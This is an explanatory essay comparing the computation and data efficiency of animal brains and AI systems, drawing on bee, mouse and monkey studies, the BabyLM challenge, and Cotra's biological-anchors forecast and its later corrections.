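Cotra had supported the assumption about brain size partly by claiming that image-recognition models were about as capable as bees and used a similar amount of computation. Shor checked this claim using a 2004 experiment in which Zhang and colleagues trained bees to fly through a three-chamber maze. A bee saw a sample picture at the entrance and then chose among four pictures on the far wall, one of which led to sugar water. The pictures showed star-shaped flowers, round flowers, plant stems and landscapes.

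The bees trained for three days, with about 80 rewarded visits each, and learned only to find the picture identical to the sample. In the hardest test, none of the four pictures was identical to the sample, and the bees had to choose the one from the same category. They were right about 60% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Shor suspects that poor eyesight held them back, since they saw each picture at a resolution of about 20 by 20 pixels.

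For comparison, Shor chose a 2019 network by Lee and colleagues that sorts images of 32 by 32 pixels into five categories after seeing one example of each. The network was right 73% of the time, while Shor estimates that the bees would have scored about 55% with five categories. Other models scored up to 90%, but Shor picked the one closest to the bees.

Shor assumes that a bee uses a third of its brain for about five seconds to make each choice, which comes to 2 × 10^10 FLOP. The network uses 2 × 10^7 FLOP per image, so bees seem to need 1,000 times as much computation. Applying that gap to Cotra's forecast would move the median date from 2050 to 2035, though Shor recommends moving it only to about 2045.

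However, the figure for the network is too low. Shor did not know how to calculate it from the network's design, and instead scaled down the computation used by a different network, ResNet-18. ResNet-18 shrinks an image to a sixteenth of its area before doing most of its computation, while Lee's network starts at full resolution and has wider layers. Counting layer by layer gives about 10^9 FLOP per image for Lee's network. The bee also had to look at five pictures, the sample and the four choices, so a fair total for the network is 5 × 10^9 FLOP. This reduces the gap from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of about four, which is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate for the bee.

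The comparison still favours the network in several ways. Lee and colleagues trained it for exactly this kind of task, whereas the bees had learned only to match identical pictures. A bee may also recognise the right picture but fly elsewhere, and it uses the same brain to navigate, forage and communicate. Bees also save computation by moving. The University of Sheffield's *New study revealing bees' secret to super-efficient learning could revolutionise AI* (2025) describes a digital model of a bee's brain that recognises complex patterns with very few cells, because the bee's flight movements simplify the signals reaching them.

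With the corrected figure, the study fits the hypothesis that AI designs from 2019 were about as good as nature's at this task. It is evidence against their being thousands of times worse, unless the bee's true computation is near the bottom of the estimated range and the biases are large.

### Monkeys and a quick glance

Recognising objects at a glance is a better test, because natural selection clearly favoured it in primates. In 2014, Charles Cadieu and colleagues at MIT showed macaques pictures of objects for a tenth of a second and recorded from neurons in the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of the visual system. A simple classifier could identify the objects about as well from the activity of the best artificial network of the time as from that of the neurons.

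Networks of that kind needed roughly 10^9 FLOP per image, or 10^10 FLOP/s at ten images a second. According to Shor, Carlsmith guesses that people use between 0.3% and 10% of the visual cortex for this sort of classification. If the visual cortex does a fifth of the brain's computation, people use between 6 × 10^11 and 2 × 10^13 FLOP/s for the task, or 60 to 2,000 times as much as the network.

But the networks were not equivalent to primate vision. In 2018, Rishi Rajalingham and colleagues found that the networks tended to confuse the same objects as monkeys and people did, but failed on different images. Vision also does much that a quick glance doesn't test, such as judging distance and following a moving animal through grass.

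### Mice in virtual fields and mazes

In *Mouse vs. AI*, Schneider, Canzano and colleagues (2025) gave mice and AI agents the same task with the same view. Each had five seconds to reach a grey object in a virtual landscape with trees, grass and moving shadows. The mice ran on a floating ball with their heads fixed, and after about 13 training sessions they routinely succeeded more than 70% of the time. When the organisers added fog and other disturbances, the mice kept succeeding, but the first agents often failed.

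Within months, an agent had closed the gap. Pham, Dao and colleagues (2026) describe the winning entry in *Navigating Simply, Aligning Deeply*. It was a network with 1.4 million parameters that succeeded 97% of the time on average and 94% in the worst conditions. A much deeper network succeeded only 51% of the time in its worst conditions, apparently because it had memorised details of its training scenes.

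The winning network's layer sizes imply that it needs about 7 × 10^6 FLOP per frame. At the 45 frames a second that the mice saw, that is 3 × 10^8 FLOP/s, about 6,000 times less than a whole mouse brain and 40 times less than a bee's. But the mouse does not need its whole brain for this task, and if it uses a hundredth of it, the network uses only about 60 times less computation than the mouse. A task that such a small network can do is too easy to show what the rest of a mouse's brain is good for.

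A harder setting gave the opposite result. In *Of Mice and Machines*, Han, Espinosa and colleagues (2025) put mice and agents in a maze with a robot predator that blew puffs of air at them. Mice avoided the predator after a single encounter, while agents typically needed several. The agents took direct routes and visited 21% of the space, while the mice waited, watched and visited 77%. But as the paper acknowledges, mice inherit a fear of predators from millions of years of evolution, and the agents started with nothing. The result therefore reflects what each side knew at the start more than how well it used its computation.

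### Simulated worms and flies

Researchers can also simulate an animal's nervous system from its connectome, a map of its neurons and the connections between them. If a simulation using 10^9 FLOP/s behaved exactly like a fly, we would know that a fly's abilities need no more than that much computation.

No simulation is that good yet. Biologists published the nematode's connectome in 1986, and Zanichelli and colleagues report that the best simulated worms can crawl in a realistic zigzag and respond to some sensory signals. The OpenWorm project, begun in 2011, can reproduce basic crawling but not the worm's ability to learn or to follow chemicals and temperatures. Simulations of the whole fruit fly brain have correctly predicted how some neurons respond and which circuits control feeding and grooming.

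These failures are not evidence that the computation estimates are too low, because a single graphics chip can run a simplified simulation of an insect's nervous system. Researchers lack data, since a connectome shows which neurons connect but not how strongly they affect each other or how hormones and similar chemicals change their behaviour. There are also perhaps only 500 people working directly on brain emulation. Even a perfect simulation would show only that engineers can copy a design that evolution found, not that they can find one as good.

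### Robots and moving animals

Movement is harder to compare, because a robot with an excellent program may still fail for lack of good motors or batteries. The programs are often small. Engineers commonly control a four-legged robot's walking with a network of fewer than a million parameters that issues about 50 commands a second. That takes less than 10^8 FLOP/s, under a hundredth of a bee's computation.

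Engineers have also imitated insect navigation using little memory. In 2024, Tom van Dijk and colleagues at Delft University of Technology built a 56-gram drone that could retrace routes of up to 100 metres by storing less than 20 bytes per metre. Opteran, a company that copies bee navigation, told Fortune (2022) that its system could navigate with one kilobyte of memory.

But each of these programs does only one job. A bee also lands on swaying flowers, escapes from spiders, remembers which flowers are worth visiting and tells its nestmates where they are. A hundred programs at 10^8 FLOP/s each would use as much computation as the whole bee, and someone would still have to make them work together. Nobody has built a robot that can do everything a bee or a mouse does, however much computation the robot uses, so evolution is still ahead when the comparison is with whole animals.

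### Why bees and mice are not generally intelligent

Some people who expect AI to need a lot of computation argue that if general intelligence took only a little, bees and mice would have evolved it, since an animal that could plan far ahead would surely do well.

One reply is that evolution selects for reproductive success, not intelligence. A worker bee lives for about six weeks in summer, so it has little time to benefit from anything that takes long to learn. A bigger brain uses more energy every day and adds weight the bee must carry. Planning is also less useful to an animal without hands to carry out its plans or language to learn from others.

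The argument also shows, at most, that general intelligence takes more than about 10^20 FLOP of learning, which is roughly what a mouse's brain performs in a two-year life. Even that conclusion assumes that natural selection would have made mice intelligent had it been possible. A bee's brain, at 1.3 × 10^10 FLOP/s, performs only about 5 × 10^16 FLOP in six weeks, while training GPT-3 took as much computation as a few thousand mouse lifetimes. The lifetime anchor starts from 10^24 FLOP, so it is compatible with the argument's conclusion.

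Elephants are a better example for the argument. They have about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as people have, and live for decades, so they may well perform more computation in a lifetime than people do. Yet they have no writing or mathematics. Most of their neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to control movement. This suggests that a lot of computation is not enough without the right design, though it does not show how hard that design is to find.

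### Moravec's paradox

Moravec observed in *Mind Children* that computers could already match adults at draughts and intelligence tests but had great difficulty seeing and moving as well as a one-year-old, a contrast now known as Moravec's paradox. He argued that this was because natural selection had worked on perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract thought was perhaps less than 100,000 years old. We find seeing easy because so much of the brain is good at it, and the oldest skills should therefore be the hardest for engineers to reproduce.

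Recent tests fit the pattern. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Misjudged positions, directions and paths made up 31%, and miscounted objects 23%.

The 73% is less striking given that 58% of the questions included an image. The contrast with people is better evidence. On an earlier, larger set of questions, people did best on vision (84%) and worst on mathematics and algorithms (76%). Models did best on mathematics (98%) and worst on vision (83%). These percentages come from different sets of questions, so only the order of the subjects can be compared. The researchers had also chosen questions that at least one model got wrong.

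Other tests gave similar results. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), which covers intuitive judgements about pictures, 53% of failures across 24 models were errors of perception and only 5% were errors of abstract reasoning. In *HumanSightBench* (2026), eight models all failed the same 16% of the 2,876 questions on every attempt.

Extra computation when answering helps little with vision. Kelly and colleagues asked questions in groups of four similar ones, and a model passed a group only if it answered all of them correctly four times. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, its mathematics score fell from 98% to 55%, but its vision score fell only from 70% to 67%. The model seems to have misread the pictures before it began to reason.

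There are other possible explanations besides evolution's long head start. Labs have far more text than recordings of physical movement, and a program can check a proof more easily than a description of a cluttered room. People also notice the paradox mostly where it holds, because it is less surprising when a machine does well at something people find easy. The paradox does not hold for recognising objects at a glance, an ancient skill that networks learned long before they could write a decent essay. The weakness in vision is also shrinking. On the same measure, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 passed 31% of the vision groups and its successor passed 62%, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra passed 90%.

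## Testing how much data people and models need

The strongest evidence that AI labs' algorithms fall short of nature's is that people learn language from much less data. A child hears roughly 10^8 words by the age of twelve, while leading models train on more than 10^13 tokens. Data efficiency is different from the computation needed to find a good learning algorithm, but the two are connected. If labs still lack an algorithm as good as the brain's, finding one will take more computation than they have used so far.

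### A ratio of data is not a ratio of computation

Children can learn a language from fewer than 100 million words, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2023). In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (2026), Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, which comes to roughly 200 million by adulthood.

Models read far more. FineWeb, a public collection of web text, holds more than 18.5 trillion tokens, according to *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026). A hundred million English words make about 130 million tokens, so a model that trained on all of FineWeb would read about 140,000 times as much as a twelve-year-old has heard:

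(1.85 × 10^13) ÷ (1.3 × 10^8) ≈ 140,000

The computation is much closer. At 10^15 FLOP/s, a brain performs about 4 × 10^23 FLOP in twelve years, slightly more than it took to train GPT-3:

| Learner | Text (tokens) | Computation (FLOP) | FLOP per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person up to age 12 | 1.3 × 10^8 | 4 × 10^23 | 3 × 10^15 |
| GPT-3 | 3 × 10^11 | 3 × 10^23 | 10^12 |

GPT-3 was trained on about 2,300 times as much language as the child hears, but the child's brain performs about 3,000 times as much computation per token. Much of the brain's computation is used for seeing and moving, so its figure for language alone would be lower. Newer models use more text and more computation, but even Grok 4's training took only about 500 times as much computation as a brain's first 32 years.

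A fair test of the algorithms would therefore give a model as little text as a child gets and as much computation as a brain performs. Researchers have trained models on that amount of text, but with far less computation.

### The BabyLM challenge

BabyLM is a yearly contest that began in 2023. Researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, or 10 million in a harder track. The organisers supply a mixture of conversations with children, stories, film subtitles and simple encyclopedia articles, though entrants can use their own text. One of the main tests, BLiMP, contains 67,000 pairs of sentences that differ in a single point of grammar. A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing scores 50%.

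*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports that the best models score 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. One person's judgements score close to 90%, and the pooled judgements of 20 people score 96%. Children process syntax much like adults by age five, after about 50 million words.

Models do worse on the rarer constructions that some linguists cite as evidence of inborn grammar. A model with the GPT-2 design scored 65% on these after training on 10 million words. Even after 50 million, it barely beat guessing on how to form questions. GPT-2 is an old design that scores only 75% on BLiMP after 100 million words, so a better network might narrow this gap.

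Wilcox et al. (2025), who organised the contest, conclude that models can learn robust rules of language from a human-sized dataset, though not yet in the way a child might. Bazin and colleagues reply that models still need more text than a person encounters to score consistently well. They also object to repeated passes over the text, arguing that a child hears each sentence only once. The organisers had defended repetition by arguing that people can keep learning from their memories. The scores partly support both sides, because models learn most common grammar from a child-sized amount of text but still fail on the cases that would best show they had learned the underlying rules.

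The 2025 round of the BabyLM Challenge limited entrants to about ten passes over the training text. *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports that in the 10-million-word track, the best entry scored 58.3 across a set of language tasks, compared with 57.3 for the best version of the previous year's winner. In the 100-million-word track, the best entry scored 58.4, below the previous winner's 63.0. Many teams presented text in order of difficulty, as a child might meet it, but changes to the networks and training methods worked better.

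BabyLM models also use very little computation. The previous winner's 100-million-word version had about 120 million parameters and processed 1.6 billion tokens, counting repeats. Training it took about 10^18 FLOP, which a brain performs in 20 minutes. The contest shows what small networks can learn from little text, but not what a network could learn from the same text with a brain's computation. This is still true of the fourth round, which kept the word limits and added a track for English, Dutch and Chinese (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026, *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*).

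### Limited text and abundant computation

The simplest way to use more computation on the same text is to train on it repeatedly. According to earlier work summarised in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), up to four passes are nearly as good as fresh text, but the gains then shrink quickly. Eventually the model overfits, meaning it memorises its training text and gets worse at predicting anything else. A bigger network can make overfitting worse. In *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained networks with 13 million to 1.2 billion parameters on 10 to 100 million words, and found that the largest network was often not the best.

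They then tried adding computation without adding parameters by passing each word through the same block of the network up to 32 times. With 10 million words, 16 repetitions worked best and raised the average score on three tests slightly, from 45.1 to 46.2.

Kim, Kotha and colleagues at Stanford had found larger savings in *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025). They used only 200 million tokens and applied two old remedies for overfitting. They penalised large parameters 30 times more strongly than usual and averaged the predictions of several separately trained networks. They estimate that ordinary training would need 5.17 times as much text to do as well. They extrapolated this figure to unlimited computation, with infinitely many infinitely large networks. They also trained an existing model further on mathematical text. Their method did better with 4 billion tokens than the usual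 method did with 73 billion, which they count as a 17.5-fold saving.

In June 2026, Mandal, Berman and colleagues went further in *q0*, using only 100 million tokens. They trained a network with 1.8 billion parameters and saved a copy after every two passes through the text. Between copies they increased the size of the training adjustments, which pushed the network towards a different solution, and then reduced them again. Each new copy also learned to imitate the predictions of the one before. The final system was a weighted average of the copies.

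With 960 passes in total, it predicted words as well as a simple baseline that had 12.9 times as much text, and answered multiple-choice questions about science and everyday physics as well as a baseline that had 16 times as much. An ensemble of separately trained networks had already achieved a tenfold saving in text for predicting words, so much of the gain came from older methods. Nearly quadrupling the number of passes, from 256 to 960, increased that saving only from about 12 times to 12.9 times.

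These savings use a lot of computation. By the usual formula, 960 passes take about 10^21 FLOP:

6 × (1.8 × 10^9) × 10^8 × 960 ≈ 10^21

Training the same network once on 12.9 times as much text would take about 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP. The method uses about 75 times as much computation, or 10^21 FLOP, to reduce the data needed by a factor of 13. But a brain performs that much computation in 12 days. Nobody has yet published an experiment that trains a model on as much text as a child encounters, using the 4 × 10^23 FLOP that a child's brain performs.

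How well the savings hold at larger scales is also uncertain. Kim and colleagues predict theirs will persist, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that extra computation brings diminishing returns as models grow and data becomes more abundant. Even if a 13-fold saving applied to all of FineWeb, a model would still need about 11,000 times as much text as a child.

### Would a bigger network close the gap?

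Larger networks need less data to reach the same performance. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, about 15 times the rumoured number of parameters in Claude Mythos, according to *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* (2026). The post suggests that the brain's size may partly explain why people need less data than models.

Patel calculates how much size could help using a well-known formula for a language model's error:

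L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other values are constants that researchers fit to experiments, and E is the error that would remain however large N and D became. When a lab divides its computation well between parameters and data, the two fractions are about equal. If N were infinite, the fraction containing N would be zero, so the other fraction could double without increasing the total error. The lab could reduce its data by a factor of 2^(1/β). Published estimates of β are about 0.28 to 0.37, which gives a factor of between 6 and 12. Patel's figure is about 10.

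So a bigger network trained in the usual way could account for about one of the five orders of magnitude. But the formula describes ordinary training on fresh text, and a different training method could have a different curve. Kim and colleagues found a method that made performance improve much faster as networks grew, although it still levelled off.

### Learning games from little play

Game-playing programs used to need enormous amounts of experience. AlphaStar learned StarCraft from about 18 years of human games and 13,300 years of play against itself, while a person can become competitive in less than a year.

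Researchers have since greatly reduced this in simpler games. The Atari 100k test allows a program about two hours of play in each game. In 2024, Shengjie Wang and colleagues' EfficientZero V2 had a median score 29% above the human baseline. It learns a model of how the game works and uses that model to predict the results of possible moves, so it can learn more from each real move. It still does badly at games that reward the player only after long exploration.

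In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes objects that imagined play is still experience. If a version of AlphaZero played 100 real games and imagined another 40 million, he would still care about the 40 million when comparing it with a person. People can't replay many chess games in their heads, because they have to stop paying attention to the world to do it. The objection matters less for a lab, because imagined games need only computation. But it does mean that two hours of real play doesn't fully measure how much the program practised.

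People also have an advantage, because they already know what ladders and monsters are. In 2018, Rachit Dubey and colleagues altered a simple platform game to remove clues that depend on this kind of knowledge. When they disguised the main objects, the time people took to finish rose from under 2 minutes to more than 20. Removing the clues largely didn't affect a program that had never learned to use most of them. Much of people's speed at new games therefore comes from what they already know, though the experiment does not show how much of that knowledge is inborn.

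Newer interactive tests use games that neither people nor AI systems have seen before. ARC-AGI-3, launched in 2026, gives players no instructions and compares how many actions people and AI systems need to work out the rules and win. Unfamiliar games test learning better than familiar ones, but prior knowledge is still hard to exclude. Another commenter on the post points out that even the earlier ARC puzzles, made of abstract coloured grids, favour anyone with human visual habits.

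### What children have besides words

Children also see, touch and act. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* argues that this experience may contain as much data as a leading model's training text, or more. Patel estimates it at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood, at least 100 times less than the text. The comparison depends on how to count data when each moment looks much like the last, and nobody has a good way to do that.

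People with fewer senses provide better evidence. Byrnes estimates that more than 99% of sensory data is visual, yet people born blind are as intelligent as anyone else, so the quantity of sensory data can't explain much of the gap. But blind children still explore the world, ask questions and get corrections, while a model in pre-training gets whatever text comes next, whether or not that text is useful for training. Being able to choose what to learn may matter more than the number of tokens.

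The brain also starts with evolved structure, so some of its learning happened during evolution. The genome is too small to store a trained network's parameters, so Patel suggests that it supplies good settings for the learning algorithm and the goals that guide it, such as curiosity. Even a little of the right structure can reduce the data a network needs. Lee and colleagues (2026) first trained a network on 160 million tokens of patterns from simple rule-based grids, and it then learned language 1.4 to 1.6 times faster. Training first on the patterns helped more than training first on ten times as much web text, but a factor of 1.6 is tiny compared with the factor of 140,000.

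Labs had little reason to use data efficiently while text was plentiful. That is changing, because the supply of web text grows by about 3% a year while the computation used for pre-training grows about fourfold, according to Kim and colleagues. By January 2026, Flapping Airplanes, a new lab working on data efficiency, had raised $180 million, according to TBPN Digest's *Flapping Airplanes raises $180M at $1.5B valuation to train human-level AI* (2026). Part of the gap may therefore reflect a lack of effort, though we can't tell how much until more people have tried to close it.

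Models can learn quickly once their training is over. A leading model can often use an unfamiliar notation correctly after seeing one example in its instructions. But models need a lot of text to acquire this skill. Charpentier and colleagues looked into testing BabyLM models through prompts alone, instead of training them further for each task. They concluded that models trained on so little data can't learn robustly from prompts, citing evidence that part of the mechanism behind this ability develops only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, at least 20 times what a child hears by age twelve.

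### Do models generalise worse than people?

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the AI company SSI, thinks the gap shows that something fundamental is missing. In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever*, published in November 2025, he says that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does well. Sutskever thinks current models are like the first student, though most people would expect the second to have the better career. A fifteen-year-old knows much less than a model but understands it more deeply, and does not make some of the mistakes that models make.

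Sutskever accepts that evolution may have given people an edge in some areas. But according to TeamDay's *Ilya Sutskever on Why Models Still Can't Generalize Like Humans*, he also thinks people learn mathematics and programming faster and more reliably than models do. Evolution could not have prepared anyone for programming, so this is a good reason to doubt that inborn knowledge explains people's whole advantage. It is not decisive, because people may learn to program using older abilities for language and planning, which evolution did shape.

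Patel adds that models remain inefficient even after pre-training. Labs employ hundreds of experts to produce examples for a single skill, while an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred teachers. In reinforcement learning, a model may attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times, whereas a student tries it once or twice. Labs may be using more examples and attempts than models need. As Patel also points out, one expensive round of training can serve billions of conversations, so labs can afford to be wasteful.

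*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes the best case for the other side, arguing that most of the gap comes from unfair comparisons, differences in size and the economics of cheap text. For example, a teenager who learns to drive in 30 hours has already had nearly two decades of training in how the world works. According to the post, better algorithms are possible, but most of them would probably save data by using more computation.

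Byrnes agrees that comparing 30 hours of lessons with a self-driving company's data is unfair and proposes another test. Any known general-purpose algorithm would get the equivalent of 18 years of videos, books and virtual worlds, followed by 30 hours of driving. He says no existing algorithm would learn to drive as well as a person this way, because companies would already be using this much easier method if it worked. In reply, the post's author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could do it with about two years of driving experience, which is still hundreds of times as much as a teenager needs.

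Byrnes's argument is stronger because his test allows for everything a teenager has learned since birth. Limited-data methods and larger networks might each reduce the data that language models need by about one order of magnitude, and their effects may overlap. That would still leave a gap of at least three orders of magnitude to be explained by richer experience, evolved structure and better algorithms, and no experiment has separated their contributions.

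The labs' poor data efficiency is evidence that their search is unfinished, but it is weaker evidence about how much computation the missing algorithm would need. Byrnes guesses that a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system with the right algorithm, while the post predicts that such a system will need more computation than today's systems do. Poor data efficiency is compatible with either view.

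### Findings that would change the estimate

Future experiments could help to settle this. In the table, the labs' efficiency means how much intelligence they get from a given amount of computation:

| Possible finding | Estimate of the labs' efficiency | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A model learns language as well as a twelve-year-old from 10^8 words and at most 10^24 FLOP | Much higher | Its learning algorithm would match the brain's in both data and computation |
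| A model does the same but needs 10^27 FLOP | Slightly higher | Labs could replace missing data with computation, but would use far more of it than a brain |
| Models level off well below a child's ability, despite years of well-funded work and a brain's computation | Lower | Labs would lack something important, and finding it would add to their total |
| Adding video and the chance to act closes most of the gap | Slightly higher | Much of the child's advantage would come from better data, not a better algorithm |
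| A small amount of built-in structure closes most of the gap | Higher if researchers found it cheaply, little changed if they copied it from the brain | Copied structure would be part of what labs inherited from evolution |
| A general-purpose model learns to drive in 30 hours after a childhood's worth of varied experience | Much higher if training takes about as much computation as a childhood | The model would pass a test that allows for people's earlier learning |
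| Trained models learn unfamiliar games in as few actions as people | Slightly higher | They would learn quickly after training, but the training itself could still be wasteful |
| The 13-fold saving in data disappears at trillions of tokens | Slightly lower | Labs could not rely on extra computation to replace data in their largest models |

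## Turning the comparison into a forecast

We can turn an estimate of how much computation intelligence requires into a forecast once we know how fast labs' computation is growing. Labs buy more computation each year, and better algorithms let them achieve more with each FLOP. Forecasters multiply the amount of computation by the gain in efficiency to get effective compute, which is the number of FLOP a training run would have taken with the methods of a reference year. If today's methods are ten times as efficient as those of 2020, a run of 10^26 FLOP today counts as 10^27 FLOP with 2020 as the reference year.

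With steady growth, the calculation takes one line:

Years to wait = log(requirement ÷ largest run so far) ÷ log(yearly growth in effective compute)

If a forecaster raises the compute budget to account for better algorithms, the compute requirement must assume the methods of the reference year. Cotra instead kept budgets in ordinary FLOP and lowered the requirement each year as algorithms improved. Both approaches give the same date, but making both adjustments counts the same progress twice.

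### Worked dates

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP in 2020, so we can start there. Suppose that transformative AI requires 10^35 FLOP with 2020 methods. In the comments on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that this would probably be enough and that Cotra gave it a 50% chance. The gap is 12 orders of magnitude. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, it gains 0.556 orders of magnitude each year, so closing the gap takes 12 ÷ 0.556, or about 22 years. The same method gives dates for evolution's 10^41 FLOP and for a faster rate:

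| Yearly growth in effective compute | Time to reach 10^35 FLOP | Time to reach 10^41 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6-fold | 22 years (about 2042) | 32 years (about 2052) |
| 10.7-fold | 12 years (about 2032) | 17 years (about 2037) |

The slower rate is roughly what Cotra assumed, and the faster one is roughly what happened after 2020.

The forecast date depends surprisingly little on how much computation labs need. Each tenfold increase in that amount adds 1.8 years at the slower growth rate and slightly less than one year at the faster rate. If labs need only a millionth of the computation evolution used, a forecaster who thinks they need all of it will predict a date about six years too late at the faster rate.

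Neither rate can last indefinitely. To reach 10^41 FLOP in 17 years, labs would need a training run of about 5 × 10^32 ordinary FLOP, 500 times what all the AI chips in the world at the end of 2025 could perform in a year. Algorithms would also have to become about 200 million times as efficient as they were in 2020.

### Cotra's assumptions about algorithms

Cotra doubted that algorithms could improve that much, and set both a speed and a limit for each anchor:

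| Anchor | Time for the requirement to halve | Largest possible reduction after 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold |
| Neural network, short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 2 years | 1,000-fold |
| Neural network, long horizon | 2 years | 10,000-fold |
| Evolution | 2 years | 100,000-fold |

If the compute requirement halves every two years, efficiency improves by 41% a year, and if it halves every three and a half years, efficiency improves by 22%. The 30% figure people quote for the whole forecast is a rough average. For the evolution anchor, the requirement falls from 10^41 FLOP in 2020 to 10^36 in about 2053 and then stays there.

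The limit matters more when algorithms improve quickly. If they became three times as efficient every year, they would reach the evolution anchor's limit in about 2030, and after that only larger budgets would help. The date in the worked example would move from 2037 to about 2043.

Cotra also expected budgets to grow more slowly once they became large relative to the world economy. This is partly why Karnofsky's *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* describes evolution's total as affordable by 2100, while the simple formula gives 2052. Cotra's median of about 2050 came from the weighted mixture of all the anchors.

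### How the forecast has done

By 2022, Cotra had moved the median to 2040. In a February 2026 review in Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander traced the error to growth rates, using figures that John Crox had compiled in 2025 from Epoch AI's data. Crox was checking Tom Davidson's 2023 version of the model, which added the effect of AI on AI research, but the corrections mostly apply to Cotra's version too.

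| Yearly growth | Assumed | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Computation in the largest training runs | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The 2.8 follows from the other two assumptions, and 3.6 appears twice by coincidence. About three-quarters of the error, measured in orders of magnitude, came from algorithms.

Cotra had warned that this part of the forecast had received less research time than any other. The main evidence was a study of image recognition in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months. Software for a standard kind of optimisation problem had improved slightly faster. Cotra assumed slower progress than either, because researchers can aim directly at a narrow benchmark but cannot yet aim at transformative AI. Transformative AI might also need separate advances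 in vision, language and movement. Alexander thinks the image benchmark was misleading because it was an easy task on which researchers had already found the simplest improvements, while frontier AI still had plenty of room to improve.

Correcting the growth rates brings the date forward, but by less than Astral Codex Ten's review suggests. The review reports that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but in Crox's calculation those numbers alone moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. The rest of the change came from Crox's judgement that 2024 AI systems could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, which lowered the model's requirement from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

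Cotra did much better on spending, predicting a billion-dollar training run by 2025. In 2022, a group of superforecasters, people with excellent records on other questions, predicted that the largest run of 2024 would cost $35 million. Epoch AI later estimated that OpenAI spent about $400 million training GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, which is a half to a third of Cotra's figure and about ten times the superforecasters'.

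The forecast was also too confident. Hobbhahn pointed out in 2022 that Cotra treated the rates of progress as fixed numbers instead of giving each a range. Partly for this reason, the model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters in 2026 considered most likely.

### Newer measurements of progress

Researchers have since measured algorithmic progress in several ways. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) collects estimates for image recognition and language models, and *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) adds one for the models with the best algorithms of their time. Converted to yearly gains, they are:

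| What improved | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Training for image recognition, in the study Cotra used | 1.7-fold | |
| Training for image recognition, in a later study | 2.5-fold | 1.4 to 8 |
| Training language models, 2012 to 2023 | 2.7-fold | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Running language models at a fixed score on a hard science test | 3.2-fold | 1.5 to 6.8 |
| Training the models with the best algorithms | 9-fold | 3 to 40 |

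The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) puts algorithmic progress at two- to sixfold a year and growth in training compute at about fivefold. Together, these multiply effective compute by 10 to 30 a year. At 10-fold growth, effective compute would reach 10^35 FLOP in about 2032 and 10^41 in about 2038, close to the earlier dates. At 30-fold growth, it would reach those levels in about 2028 and 2032.

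All of these calculations assume that an algorithmic improvement multiplies efficiency by the same amount in small and large projects. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the gain from the most important improvements depends on the size of the project. An earlier study had estimated that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues removed the main improvements from a small model, they could account for less than a tenfold gain, and they estimated that untested improvements would multiply it by less than ten. A total gain below 100-fold over 11 years is less than about 1.5-fold a year, which is not far from what Cotra assumed.

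Most of the remaining gain seems to come from two changes that help large projects more than small ones. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that processes text one word at a time. A transformer needed about 8 times less computation than an LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. At the scale of 2017's models, the estimated saving was 77-fold. The other change was a better balance between the size of a model and the amount of text it learns from. Gundlach and colleagues account for a total gain of 3,360-fold, and these two changes make up 88% of it on a logarithmic scale. But their largest test networks had fewer than 30 million parameters, so the figures for large models depend on a long extrapolation.

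If they are right, labs got much of their efficiency gain by using better algorithms at ever larger scales. The two kinds of growth in the formula are then not independent, and a halt in spending would also slow measured algorithmic progress.

### What fast progress says about efficiency

Rapid progress shows that earlier methods were wasteful. If labs in 2023 could match a result with 22,000 times less computation than labs in 2012, more than 99.99% of the earlier computation was unnecessary. But it does not show how much waste is left. Progress so far is consistent with either another tenfold gain or another billionfold gain, and Cotra's limits were guesses about where progress would stop.

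The claim that labs are about as efficient as natural selection also needs a date. Cotra's anchor assumes that the two were equal in 2020. If labs' efficiency triples each year, they would be about 60,000 times as efficient as natural selection by 2030, so the two could be about equal for only a few years.

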